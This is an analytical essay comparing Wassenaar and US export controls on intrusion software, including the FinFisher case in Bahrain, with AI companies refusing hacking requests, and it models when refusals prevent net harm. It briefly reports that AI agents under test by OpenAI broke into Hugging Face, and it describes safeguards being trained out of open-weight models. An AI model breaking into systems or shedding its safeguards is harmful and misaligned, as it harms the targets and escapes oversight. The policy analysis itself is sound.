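# Refusing to help with hacking when substitutes exist: lessons from export controls on intrusion software

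## Hacking tools, export licences and AI refusals

People who protect computer networks use largely the same tools as people who break into them. For example, a program can test whether a stranger could get into a hospital's server by trying to get in. Software firms that sell such tools, governments that license the sales and AI companies whose models can write the code all have to decide whom to help, usually before they see what the customer does with that help.

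One instrument for that decision is the export licence, which a seller must obtain before sending certain items abroad. Another is refusal by AI companies, whose models, or filters around them, decline some requests for help with hacking. With either instrument, a customer whom one supplier turns away may get the same help from another, and may have wanted it for defence.

Export controls on hacking tools have a longer history than AI refusals. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control, added an entry to its control list on systems for creating, delivering or directing "intrusion software". In export law, "dual-use" means usable for both civilian and military ends, though elsewhere the term covers anything with both legitimate and harmful uses. Security researchers soon objected that the entry also described their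 work.

### The steps of a break-in

A hypothetical example shows how close the two kinds of work are. A hospital runs its appointments website on a server whose software has a flaw, called a vulnerability, that lets a stranger run commands on the machine by sending it the right input. The software's maker has published a fix, but the hospital has not installed it. If the maker did not know about the flaw, it would be a zero-day, and there would be no fix to install.

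For a penetration test, the hospital hires a security firm and gives it written permission to attack the hospital's systems to find weaknesses. The tester scans the website, recognises the outdated version and sends an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers did not intend. The exploit gets her in, and the code that then runs is the payload, here a small program that contacts her server and waits for instructions. That server and its software are her command and control. She uses them to search the machine, finds an administrator's password in a forgotten file and reaches the patient records. She takes a screenshot as proof, removes her program and tells the hospital what to repair.

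A criminal who finds the same website a month earlier can run the same scan, send the same exploit and install the same payload. He then copies the records, encrypts the hospital's disks and demands a ransom. Until he starts copying, a log of his session would look like a log of hers. The difference is that her security firm has a contract for the work, which can't be seen from the exploit.

Commercial spyware packages these steps into a finished product for police and intelligence agencies. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes spyware as a tool that an operator can insert into a phone or computer undetected and then use to monitor, and in some cases control, the device remotely. *From Bahrain With Love* (Citizen Lab, 2012) examines a real case, in which Bahraini pro-democracy activists received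 malicious files by email in April and May 2012. One email appeared to come from an Al Jazeera correspondent. The attachments looked like pictures because a hidden character that reverses the direction of text disguised the end of the file name. Opening one displayed a photograph and also installed the payload.

The program then hid inside Windows processes and ran different code depending on which antivirus product it found. It collected screenshots, keystrokes, passwords and Skype calls, and sent them to a command-and-control server at an address belonging to Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company. The researchers found the word "finspy" in the memory of an infected test machine and suspected that the program was FinSpy, part of the FinFisher suite, which the British firm Gamma International distributed. According to Citizen Lab, the emails got the program onto the machine through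 a misleading file name and a click, without any software exploit. A rule covering only exploits would therefore not have applied to this attack.

### How an export licence works

A licensing system starts from a control list, which contains technical descriptions of goods, software and technology. A firm needs a licence to export a product that fits one of these descriptions. It can usually export a product that falls just outside them without a licence, although many states keep "catch-all" powers over unlisted items when the user or intended use raises concern. According to Bromley and Maletta's summary of the Wassenaar guidelines, a licence application should give the item's specifications and identify the applicant, purchaser, end-user and end-use. Officials can approve the sale, block it or attach conditions to how the buyer may use the product. Licence exceptions let firms export without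 applying in situations that the government has approved in advance. One US exception covers certain exports to the US government or on its behalf.

Sharing software can count as an export even if the software never leaves the United States. Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and applies dual-use export rules, transmitting an item out of the country in any manner is an export. So is releasing "technology" or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If a security firm in Texas lets an Indian engineer on a work visa read the source code of a listed tool, it has exported the code to India. Giving her only the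 compiled program would not be a deemed export. For an industry that hires internationally and shares findings by email and chat, the clause on deemed exports matters about as much as the one on sending items abroad.

Governments negotiate the entries on most such lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western states had restricted trade with the Eastern bloc. It had 33 founding members and now has 42, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India and nearly all of the European Union. China and Israel are not members, though Israeli law adopts the Wassenaar lists. Bromley and Maletta count at least 22 non-member states that apply the dual-use list. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, all members normally meet in a plenary each December in Vienna, which makes every decision by consensus and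 in confidence. Any member can therefore block a new entry or a correction to an old one. Agreement on new entries has reportedly become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on which items to control, but the founding text in its *Basic Documents* (2015) makes the decision to transfer an item or deny the transfer the "sole responsibility" of each state. One member's denial does not oblige the others to deny similar sales. A member that approves a deal essentially identical to one that another member has denied in the previous three years must notify the rest within 60 days, but this duty covers only items on two lists of especially sensitive goods. If the United Kingdom refuses a buyer, Italy may therefore fill the same order without breaking any rule of the Arrangement.

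An entry also does not bind any company until a state puts it into national law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) pointed out within days of the 2013 plenary. States do this at very different speeds. Israel's export law referred to the lists "as periodically updated", so new entries took effect there at once. South Africa's law referred to the 2010 edition, so later additions had no force until somebody amended the reference. The European Union copies the entries into its own regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but it did not enact the 2010 changes until April 2012. It still uses this method. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports a September 2026 update that brought the EU list into line with decisions from 2025.

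In the United States, BIS writes each Wassenaar entry into its Commerce Control List. Item 4.A.5, the entry on intrusion software, was to become 4A005. In its May 2015 proposal in the Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, BIS gave a commercial reason for keeping up with the Arrangement, which was that implementing the changes gives US companies "a level playing field with their competitors" in other member states. This is true as long as the competitors' governments implement the same entry, read it the same way, and grant and deny roughly the same licences. Implementing the changes does not protect US companies against competitors in states that apply no such list.

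### Why the controls arose

Much of the pressure for the 2013 entries came from the Arab Spring. According to the BBC's September 2011 report *UK firm denies 'cyber-spy' deal with Egypt*, Egyptians who stormed the state security service's headquarters found files describing an offer from Gamma to supply FinFisher. The files also described a five-month trial in which the secret police had broken into email accounts and recorded encrypted Skype calls. Gamma denied supplying the program.

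Britain's business department told the BBC that FinFisher needed no export licence because it did not use encryption. Before 2012 the dual-use list covered surveillance products mainly through its entries on cryptography, so a program for secretly taking over a computer needed a licence if its encryption was strong enough and otherwise might not. The department's claim that FinFisher did not use encryption looks doubtful, because Citizen Lab found two standard ciphers, AES-256 and RSA, protecting the stolen data in the Bahraini samples, though the department may have had a different version in mind. William Hague, then foreign secretary, promised to look at the controls critically and conceded that software was a grey area, since "there can be many many uses for a given piece of software".

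Leaked company files reported by The Intercept (2014) showed that FinFisher helped Bahrain install spyware on 77 computers between 2010 and 2012, a period that included the crackdown on protesters. The targets included human rights lawyers and an opposition leader. In Libya, the French firm Amesys had provided Muammar Gaddafi's government with a different kind of surveillance technology, which monitored traffic across a network without breaking into individual machines. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* records that French investigating judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture in 2021, and that all of them asked for the charges to be dismissed.

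The 2013 entries follow the same division between products. According to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* (also carried by IFEX, 2013), they began as separate proposals. France proposed controlling systems that analyse internet traffic on a national scale. Britain, where Gamma was based, proposed controlling what it called "Advanced Persistent Threat Software", which became the entry on intrusion software. The plenary of 3 and 4 December 2013 adopted both.

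Campaigners wanted the controls to protect dissidents, but the Arrangement exists to prevent build-ups of arms and military technology that threaten international and regional security. Its public statement gave that as the reason for the new entries and did not mention human rights. A licensing officer can weigh the risk of repression when reviewing an application, but the founding text does not require it.

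Privacy International cautiously welcomed the entries but warned that the one on intrusion software might cover more than its drafters intended. Its *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials who had worked on the drafting told the group they had never meant to cover legitimate research tools. There is little reason to doubt them, but exporters have to follow the text of an entry even if its drafters intended something narrower.

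### Hosted models, open-weight models and refusals

AI companies now face a version of the same choice. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, and users reach it over the internet, so the operator can monitor requests, block them and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own machines. The Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many such models. A refusal can come from the model itself, which is trained to decline some requests, or from a separate filter that blocks the question or the answer. Developers train open-weight models to refuse too, but anyone who has the file can train the refusals out again, and the developer can't monitor this or recall the file.

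An export control applies only to dealings with foreign customers and foreign colleagues, so it doesn't affect a criminal who buys from a supplier in his own country. A hosted model can refuse a user anywhere. But a licensing officer has a form that names the purchaser and the end-use, and weeks to check it. A model answers within seconds and often knows little more about the user than what the user has typed, so it may be unable to distinguish a hospital's security tester from an attacker who also claims to have permission.

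### Chronology

- 2013: The Wassenaar plenary adds the entries on intrusion software and on internet surveillance systems.
- 2015: BIS proposes a US rule to implement them, and drops it after objections from the security industry.
- 2017: Wassenaar members add notes that exempt vulnerability disclosure (reporting flaws so that someone can repair them) and the response to cyber incidents. As Bromley and Maletta point out, the notes do not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools.
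- 2021–22: BIS issues a second rule, this time with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports, and brings it into force in March 2022.
- 2026: In July, according to the evaluation group METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In each of these disputes, somebody proposes a unilateral restriction, meaning a limit that one supplier adopts while others keep supplying, or tries to turn one into a joint limit. An attacker who meets such a limit may find a substitute, which is another source of some or all of the same help. Part of the harm the limit was meant to prevent then happens anyway, and that part is called displacement. A defender who meets the same limit loses time or goes without the help. When does one supplier's refusal prevent more harm than it causes, and does the answer change once anyone can download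 a capable model for free?

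## When refusing changes what an attacker can do

The usual objection to a unilateral restriction is that customers will get the same thing elsewhere, so refusing them is pointless. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, made this argument in 2014 after Hong Kong's riot police had used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. He said that many suppliers worldwide sold the gas and that the police "could buy CS gas from the US". James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that the sale leaves the victims no worse off because somebody else would have made it.

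Philosophers who write about careers make the same comparison when they discuss replaceability. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. Similarly, a supplier that refuses an attacker prevents only the harm that the attacker could have done with its help but can't do with anyone else's. Refusing prevents no harm if the substitute is perfect, but it prevents most of the harm if the substitute is poor, even if every attacker switches to it.

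### What has to be true for refusing to be useless

Refusing to help attackers is useless if a substitute exists, they know about it and can use it, it is as good as the help they were refused, and switching to it takes no extra time, money or effort. If refusing also has downsides, it does more harm than good. These conclusions are weaker when any of the premises is only partly true.

"Hacking help" is too broad a category for anyone to say whether it has a substitute. The break-in at the hospital needed a scan, an exploit, a payload and a command-and-control server. If an attacker can find free software for everything except a working exploit for that version of the website's software, a supplier who refuses to write the exploit may stop the whole attack, while one who refuses to help with the scan achieves nothing.

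Whether attackers can use a substitute depends on their skill and resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the users of open-weight models into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on ready-made software and published tricks for getting round safeguards. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams can rework it thoroughly, and the best-resourced actors have means comparable to those of the model's original developer. Many people can't run or retrain the largest models, which take substantial computing power and expertise. But once a professional team has stripped the safeguards from a model and published the result, ordinary users can download it without knowing how to retrain a model themselves. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases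 open-weight models itself and so has no obvious motive to exaggerate this danger.

The relevant measure of a substitute model's quality is how much of the harm an attacker can still do with it. This is hard to judge from test scores, because an exploit either opens the server or doesn't. A model that scores 60% as well as another on a test of hacking skill may be worthless to an attacker who needs one difficult exploit to work, but just as good as the better model if the target is easy or the attacker can try ten times.

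Switching to a substitute usually has some drawback. Christensen points out that buyers do not normally choose a particular arms supplier unless it offers something the others lack, such as a lower price or better weapons, so a seller should start by presuming that its sale makes a difference. The same presumption applies to helping an attacker who keeps asking a hosted model when he could download another. It may be wrong, since he may be using the hosted model out of habit and switch after the first refusal.

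The table gives rough grades for three kinds of substitute that an attacker could turn to after a hosted model refuses to help. The grades come from reasoning about each one, not from measurements.

| Substitute | Quality | Price | Delay | Skill needed | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's hosted model | Can be equal | A subscription | Minutes | No more than before | The new operator can watch him too |
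| An open-weight model on his own machine | Depends on how far open models trail hosted ones | Free file, but expensive hardware for the largest models | Hours or days | Some, less if somebody has published a version without safeguards | No operator sees his requests |
| A criminal who sells tools or access | Varies, and the seller may cheat | Often high | Days or weeks | Little | Police may catch the seller or pose as one |

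The number of attackers who switch to a substitute depends mostly on its price, the delay it causes, the skill it requires and their fear of detection. Those who switch can do less harm if the substitute is worse.

### Putting the premises into a formula

These considerations fit into one line:

net benefit = A·b·h·(1 − s·q) − D·f·v·(1 − s′·q′)

The left half is the harm that a refusal prevents. A is the number of requests from attackers, b is the share of them that the supplier blocks, and h is the harm that would follow from each request if the supplier helped. A share s of the blocked attackers switches to a substitute, whose quality relative to the refused help is q. Displacement, as a share of the blocked harm, is s·q. The right half is the protection that defenders lose. D is the number of requests from defenders, f is the share of them that the supplier wrongly blocks, and v is the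 protection that help with each blocked request would have provided. For defenders, s′ is the share who switch and q′ is the quality of the substitute they find.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A supplier receives 1,000 requests for help with offensive security, 20 from attackers and 980 from defenders. It blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 12% of the defenders'. Each attacker's request would lead to 100 units of harm and each defender's to 5 units of protection. Of the blocked attackers, 70% switch to a substitute that is 60% as good, so displacement is 42%. Half of the blocked defenders also switch to it. The refusals prevent 20 × 0.9 × 100 × 0.58 = 1,044 units of harm and deprive defenders of 980 × 0.12 × 5 × 0.7 = 412 units of protection, which leaves a net benefit of 632.

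The next table varies only the substitute and how many blocked users switch to it. In the three middle rows, half of the blocked defenders switch, and the substitute works as well for them as for attackers.

| Invented case | Harm prevented | Defenders' loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute exists | 1,800 | 588 | +1,212 |
| 70% of attackers switch; substitute 60% as good | 1,044 | 412 | +632 |
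| 70% of attackers switch; substitute equally good | 540 | 294 | +246 |
| 95% of attackers switch; substitute equally good | 90 | 294 | −204 |
| All attackers and defenders switch; substitute equally good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the defenders' loss stays at 412, the refusals break even when displacement reaches about 77%. Below that, they do more good than harm, even though most of the harm they were meant to prevent may still happen. Evidence that half of all refused attackers go elsewhere and succeed therefore doesn't show that the supplier should stop refusing.

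The last row is the situation people usually have in mind when they say "they will get it elsewhere", and there refusing is pointless but harmless. If attackers and defenders replace the same share of the help they lose, the benefit and cost of refusing shrink in proportion, so a refusal that was worthwhile without a substitute never becomes harmful. With these numbers, refusing does net harm only if attackers replace more of what they lost than defenders do. There is reason to expect this, because a penetration tester, unlike a criminal, may need her employer's and her client's approval before she feeds a hospital's data into an unfamiliar tool. But if the substitute is sold by criminals, defenders can't use it at all, and many attackers will hesitate to use it too.

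The result also depends heavily on how many users are attackers. In the first worked case, the supplier turns away 18 attackers and about 118 defenders, and the refusals do more good than harm only because an attack does twenty times as much harm as one defender's request does good. If attackers sent 8 of the 1,000 requests instead of 20, the net benefit would fall almost to zero, even if the substitute stayed the same. Suppliers can't directly observe how many users are attackers, since attackers claim to be defenders.

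Averages can also mislead when attackers differ in skill. Suppose that three of the 18 blocked attackers are skilled groups, each able to do 500 units of harm, and the other 15 are amateurs who can do 20 each. The total is still 1,800. If only the three groups switch, and their skill makes up for the weaker tool, five out of six blocked attackers give up but displacement is 83%. The refusals prevent 300 units of harm, less than the 412 they do to defenders. The switching share therefore has to be measured by harm rather than by the number of attackers. For crimes in which amateurs do most of the damage, the same reasoning favours refusal.

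### Delay and loss of sight

The formula leaves out time. In the hospital's case, a fix for the flaw already existed, but nobody had installed it. An attacker who could have broken in on Tuesday with a hosted model's help may need three more weeks to set up a substitute. If the hospital installs the fix during those weeks, the attack fails even if the substitute is as good as the hosted model.

Even a modest delay can change the result substantially. In the worst case above, 95% of attackers switch to an equally good substitute. If half of the targets have repaired their systems by the time those attackers are ready, displacement drops from 95% to 47.5%, and the net result rises from −204 to +651. This assumes that defenders use the time to make repairs. If they needed the same help to find and repair the flaw, refusal delays them too. With a zero-day, delay helps only if somebody discovers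 the flaw in the meantime.

A developer can also create such a delay on purpose. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then to a wider group through a hosted service, and later to the public as downloadable weights. Releasing the weights permanently ended the delay, whereas the operator of a hosted model can keep refusing requests.

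The other omission counts against refusing. The operator of a hosted model can notice that a user is probing hospitals, close the account and perhaps warn the hospitals. When that user moves to an open-weight model on his own machine, the operator can no longer see what he does. Tse and colleagues note that the new model's developer can't trace misuse back to its source.

Suppose a supplier that refused nobody could stop a fifth of the attackers' harm by watching them. Serving them would then lead to 1,440 units of harm instead of 1,800, while refusing them would still leave 756 units from the attackers who go elsewhere, with nobody watching. The net benefit of refusing in the first worked case falls from 632 to 272. If watching would stop about 35% of the harm, refusing and serving are equally good.

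A similar defence of staying in the market exists for weapons. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, a philosophical paper on British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, considers the argument that selling puts Britain in a position to limit the unjust harm that the Saudis inflict. The strength of that argument depends on how able and willing the seller is to use that position. AI operators may lack the ability. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that operators can monitor closed models better than open ones, but that looking for vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse. An operator may therefore mistake an attacker for a security tester. If it can't tell them apart well enough to refuse accurately, it will also have trouble catching attackers through monitoring, although a long record of an account's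 behaviour offers more evidence than a single request. An operator can also refuse a user's requests and keep monitoring the account, but only until the user leaves.

### Foreign availability in export law

US export law has a procedure for testing whether a substitute makes a control ineffective. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an exporter can ask the government to lift a control, or to approve a licence it has denied, on the ground that the buyer can get the item elsewhere. The exporter must provide evidence, such as foreign manufacturers' catalogues, photographs or eyewitness statements. BIS then assesses whether the item is available in fact to the country concerned, comes from a source outside the United States, is available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective, and is of comparable quality.

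The definitions are more careful than the usual political version of the argument. Comparable quality covers function, performance, maintainability, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, so a foreign product that is only superficially similar does not qualify. For most destinations, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available if a buyer can get it only under a licence from another country that cooperates with the United States on controls. By the same logic, a second hosted model that refuses the same requests is not a substitute for the first.

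BIS applied the test to machines that etch circuits into computer chips. According to a February notice in the Federal Register (2015), an industry association claimed in July 2014 that China already had comparable equipment. Officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese-made tool. The government concluded that enough comparable machines were available to make the control ineffective, and BIS sent the State Department a proposal to have the Wassenaar Arrangement remove the entry. Such a finding covers only one item at a particular time. In October 2022, the United States introduced new controls on chip-making equipment for China, which BIS (2023) later updated.

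A positive finding does not always end a control. The President can keep it on national-security grounds but must then actively negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to remove the foreign source. It makes sense to let a government keep a control that it knows buyers can get around while it tries to persuade the other suppliers to join.

The procedure applies only to items that the government controls for national security, so an official who denies spyware to a police force on human rights grounds does not have to consider whether a supplier in Italy will sell it instead. It also does not cover encryption products that the United States moved from its munitions list to the dual-use list in 1996. Its list of "controlled countries" is outdated and still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

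Congress has also softened its position on unilateral controls for items available abroad. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the law as amended in 1988 barred unilateral national-security controls unless the government had determined that no foreign source existed. The current statute, the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, has a milder warning that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". It directs the government to limit unilateral controls to protecting specific US interests and describes multilateral controls as the most effective. The milder wording fits the arithmetic above better than a flat prohibition does, because a control that only partly works can still be worth having.

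### Marginal risk in the debate on open models

The debate on open-weight AI uses a similar test. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that an open model adds beyond that of closed models or older technology, such as web search. Their method has six steps. An analyst describes a specific threat, including the attackers and their resources, then establishes how much risk exists without open models and what defences are in place. She next looks for evidence that open models add risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states her assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

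"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, used software that finds vulnerabilities automatically as its cybersecurity example. Attackers already had programs that bombard software with random input until it breaks, and free penetration-testing tools such as Metasploit. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. The paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open models, and judged the marginal risk low. Models have improved so much since then that its assessment is out of date. The paper anticipated this by listing among its assumptions that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

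Whether refusing changes what an attacker can do depends on what the analyst compares the model with. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the risk that full use of AI adds to a baseline in which attackers gain nothing significant from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, compares them with existing models, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a model that looks dangerous in the first can look nearly harmless in the second. The first helps a hospital estimate how much more danger it faces, and the second helps a company decide whether to add one more model to those already available.

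The second comparison has a weakness when many developers use it, because each model released becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five developers in turn each add 5% to the existing risk, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 28%. Tse and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. There is also little agreement on how much risk each release adds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

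Foreign availability and marginal risk both compare the world with the supplier's help to the world without it. For foreign availability, BIS has to decide yes or no on a particular item, whereas marginal risk is a matter of degree and also depends on how well society can defend itself. BIS must also consider quantity, which matters for etching machines because a Chinese factory that makes ten a year can't equip an industry. Quantity hardly matters for software, since one published copy can serve everyone who has the hardware to run it.

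Both tests cover mainly the left half of the formula. A finding of foreign availability is a judgement that displacement is close to complete, and an estimate of marginal risk measures how much harm remains after displacement and defence. Neither test measures how much the restriction hinders defenders. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the marginal risk, and so can't by itself determine whether the model should be released.

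### Refusing to take part

Even if the substitute were perfect and every attacker would switch to it, so that one supplier's refusal changed nothing, many people would still refuse to help. In his Nobel lecture, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person's simple step is to take no part in the lie, which may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Jonathan Glover named this the Solzhenitsyn principle in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*.

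Glover connects the principle with Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town as soldiers prepare to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If only the outcome matters, Jim should obviously accept. Williams thought the choice was not obvious, because a person's sense of what he could never bring himself to do is part of who he is, and he loses his integrity if he treats that sense as one more unpleasant feeling to weigh.

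Glover disagreed with Williams. He thought that a person who refuses to shoot preserves his own moral purity while others suffer the consequences. He also thought that people who accept the principle confuse judging a person with judging an act. We can admire someone's horror of killing and still think it led him to the wrong decision. The principle also depends on the disputed idea that doing harm is worse than deliberately allowing the same harm.

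Yet Glover did not think that "someone else will do it" excuses very much. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because another candidate would otherwise fill it. Glover replies that the scientist has overlooked the side effects of refusing. If the scientist turns the job down on principle, he may slightly lower the standing of such work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One person's act can also lead others to follow, as when each person who abandons a currency gives the next a reason to do the same. A supplier that refuses may similarly make it easier for others to refuse, or strengthen its case when it asks a government to impose the same rule on all suppliers. None of this is certain, and Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a family to feed may have no such influence.

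A related excuse is that one's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They then switch to taking one bean each from every plate, so that no bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total. An attacker can divide his work in the same way, asking one model to explain an error message and another to tidy up a script. The models' operators can't excuse themselves on the grounds that each answer was trivial, although they may well say that they couldn't have known what it was for.

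Christensen sketches another objection to selling that doesn't depend on the seller's moral purity. A government that arms an oppressive regime because others would do so anyway profits from the victims' misfortune, which includes having so many suppliers willing to arm their oppressors. He cites Victor Tadros's variant of Jim's story, in which the soldier will kill one villager whatever Jim does and offers Jim some jelly beans to do it for him. Tadros thinks Jim would surely be wrong to accept, even though the villager would be no worse off. Christensen adds that the cases are not quite parallel, because Jim has to kill to get the jelly beans, while an arms firm is paid even if its weapons never harm anyone.

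He gives more weight to a harm that a sale causes even when another supplier would have sold the same weapons. People under attack may reasonably take a foreign government's sale as a sign that it doesn't care what happens to them, which adds insult to the injury from the weapons. Even someone who cares only about outcomes has to count this insult, because it is a consequence of the sale. It is probably a small harm compared with the damage the weapons do, but it can decide a case when everything else is equal.

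Arguments about complicity have more force against a spyware firm than against a company whose model answers strangers. FinFisher's staff knew which government they were helping in Bahrain. Sometimes a request to a hosted model is just as clear. If a user asks for help extorting a hospital whose files he has just encrypted, the company has good reason to refuse, even if ten other models would help. Most requests are less clear. Of the roughly 136 requests that the supplier refuses in the worked example, about 118 come from people protecting networks, and wanting to avoid taking part in crime is no reason to refuse them. The supplier can't tell which are the other 18, so it still has to estimate how much its refusals hinder defenders and how much harm they prevent.

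## The 2013 definition of intrusion software and its faults

The people who draft export controls also have to separate attackers' tools from defenders', and must do so before anyone applies for a licence. For many items on the Wassenaar list, they can use a measurement. The entry on computers depends partly on calculating speed, which an engineer can measure without knowing what the owner wants the computer for. The plenary that added intrusion software also raised one of the speed thresholds from 3 to 8 "Weighted TeraFLOPS" (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Summary of Changes*, 2013). Nobody had a comparable number for hacking tools, so the drafters defined intrusion software by how it behaves.

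### The wording

Software counts as "intrusion software" if it meets two conditions. First, its makers must have "specially designed or modified" it so that it escapes monitoring tools or defeats protective countermeasures. Second, it must extract data from a computer or other networked device, modify data there, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions supplied from outside.

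Monitoring tools are programs or devices, such as antivirus products and firewalls, that watch what happens on a machine. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, and the drafters gave three examples. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running stored data as if it were a program. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Sandboxing confines a program so it can't reach the rest of the machine. An execution path is the sequence of instructions a program follows. The exploit in the hospital example makes the web server's program follow the attacker's commands instead of its own sequence.

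Spyware can meet the definition without using an exploit. FinSpy used none in Bahrain, but it still met the definition because it adapted to the antivirus product it found and copied passwords.

The drafters excluded debuggers, tools for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and hypervisors, which run virtual computers on a real one. They also excluded software that enforces copyright restrictions and software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover devices.

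### Controlling the tools around it

Software that meets the definition doesn't itself need a licence. Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 instead control equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Members later changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control". Entry 4.E.1.c controls "technology", meaning technical data and assistance, for developing intrusion software.

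John King, a British licensing official, explained this two-step structure in a Wassenaar Arrangement briefing, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each piece of intrusion software is different, and controlling it directly could make every infected device a potential export violation. A traveller who unknowingly carried spyware abroad on her phone would be exporting it. Negotiators also told Privacy International that controlling malware itself would make it harder for researchers and antivirus companies to exchange samples.

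The structure suits commercial spyware well. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a study for the digital rights group Access, Anderson used leaked catalogues and manuals to sort the products of FinFisher and its competitor Hacking Team. The table gives his results for some of FinFisher's products.

| Product | Function | Needs a licence under the 2013 entries? |
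|---|---|---|
| FinSpy | Runs on the target's device and collects data | No, because it is itself intrusion software |
| FinSpy Agent | Console from which the operator manages targets | Yes, as software for operating it |
| FinSpy Master | Server that collects data from infected devices | Yes, as software for communicating with it |
| FinFly Web | Creates fake websites that offer FinSpy as an update | Yes, as software for delivering it |
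| FinFly ISP | Sits at an internet provider and inserts FinSpy into downloads | Yes, as equipment for delivering it |

FinSpy itself needs no export licence, but it is of little use to a government that can't also buy the console and the server.

The list also exempts public-domain software and any software that people can obtain without restriction and install without substantial help from the supplier. Free penetration-testing tools such as Metasploit therefore need no licence. Neither do BlackShades and DarkComet, two openly sold spy programs that state-affiliated hackers have used against dissidents. BlackShades cost $40, while FinFisher charged at least €1,170 per target.

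The exemption for generally available software applies to intrusion software because, as Anderson notes, the drafters put intrusion software in the list's computers category. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that the exemption does not extend to the information-security category. They see this as a loophole through which the controls could reach any security software.

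### Hard cases

Intrusion software itself can be exported freely, but the tools for producing it and the technology for developing it cannot. The controls therefore also restrict the tools and technology behind any harmless or protective program that meets the definition.

Researchers who find a flaw in a Windows program often prove it by making the program open the calculator, which harms nobody. If the proof has to get past ASLR or a sandbox, it meets the definition, because it makes the program run instructions from outside. iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* reports that British officials, in their 2015 guidance, said they would probably exempt a description of such research if the only outcome was "to launch a calculator process". Tom Cross, chief technology officer of a security start-up, replied that launching the calculator still counts as running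 outside instructions, and that no clear line separates it from malicious code. He was right about the definition's wording. An attacker can often replace the harmless last step of such an exploit and keep the difficult part. The officials were presumably looking for a sign that the author meant no harm, but the definition doesn't take intent into account.

A malware sandbox is a closed environment in which an analyst runs a suspicious program and records what it does. Malware often checks whether it is being watched, so the sandbox hides its monitoring software and gives the malware false information about the machine. In the Microsoft paper *Rethinking Intrusion Software*, Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues (2016) call this "almost rootkit like behavior". A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence. The sandbox extracts data, and if the malware's own checks count as a monitoring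 tool, it also avoids detection by one. The drafters' examples of monitoring tools are all products that protect a machine, and a sensible official would probably limit the term to such products. However, the drafters' general wording covers any software that monitors processes on a device.

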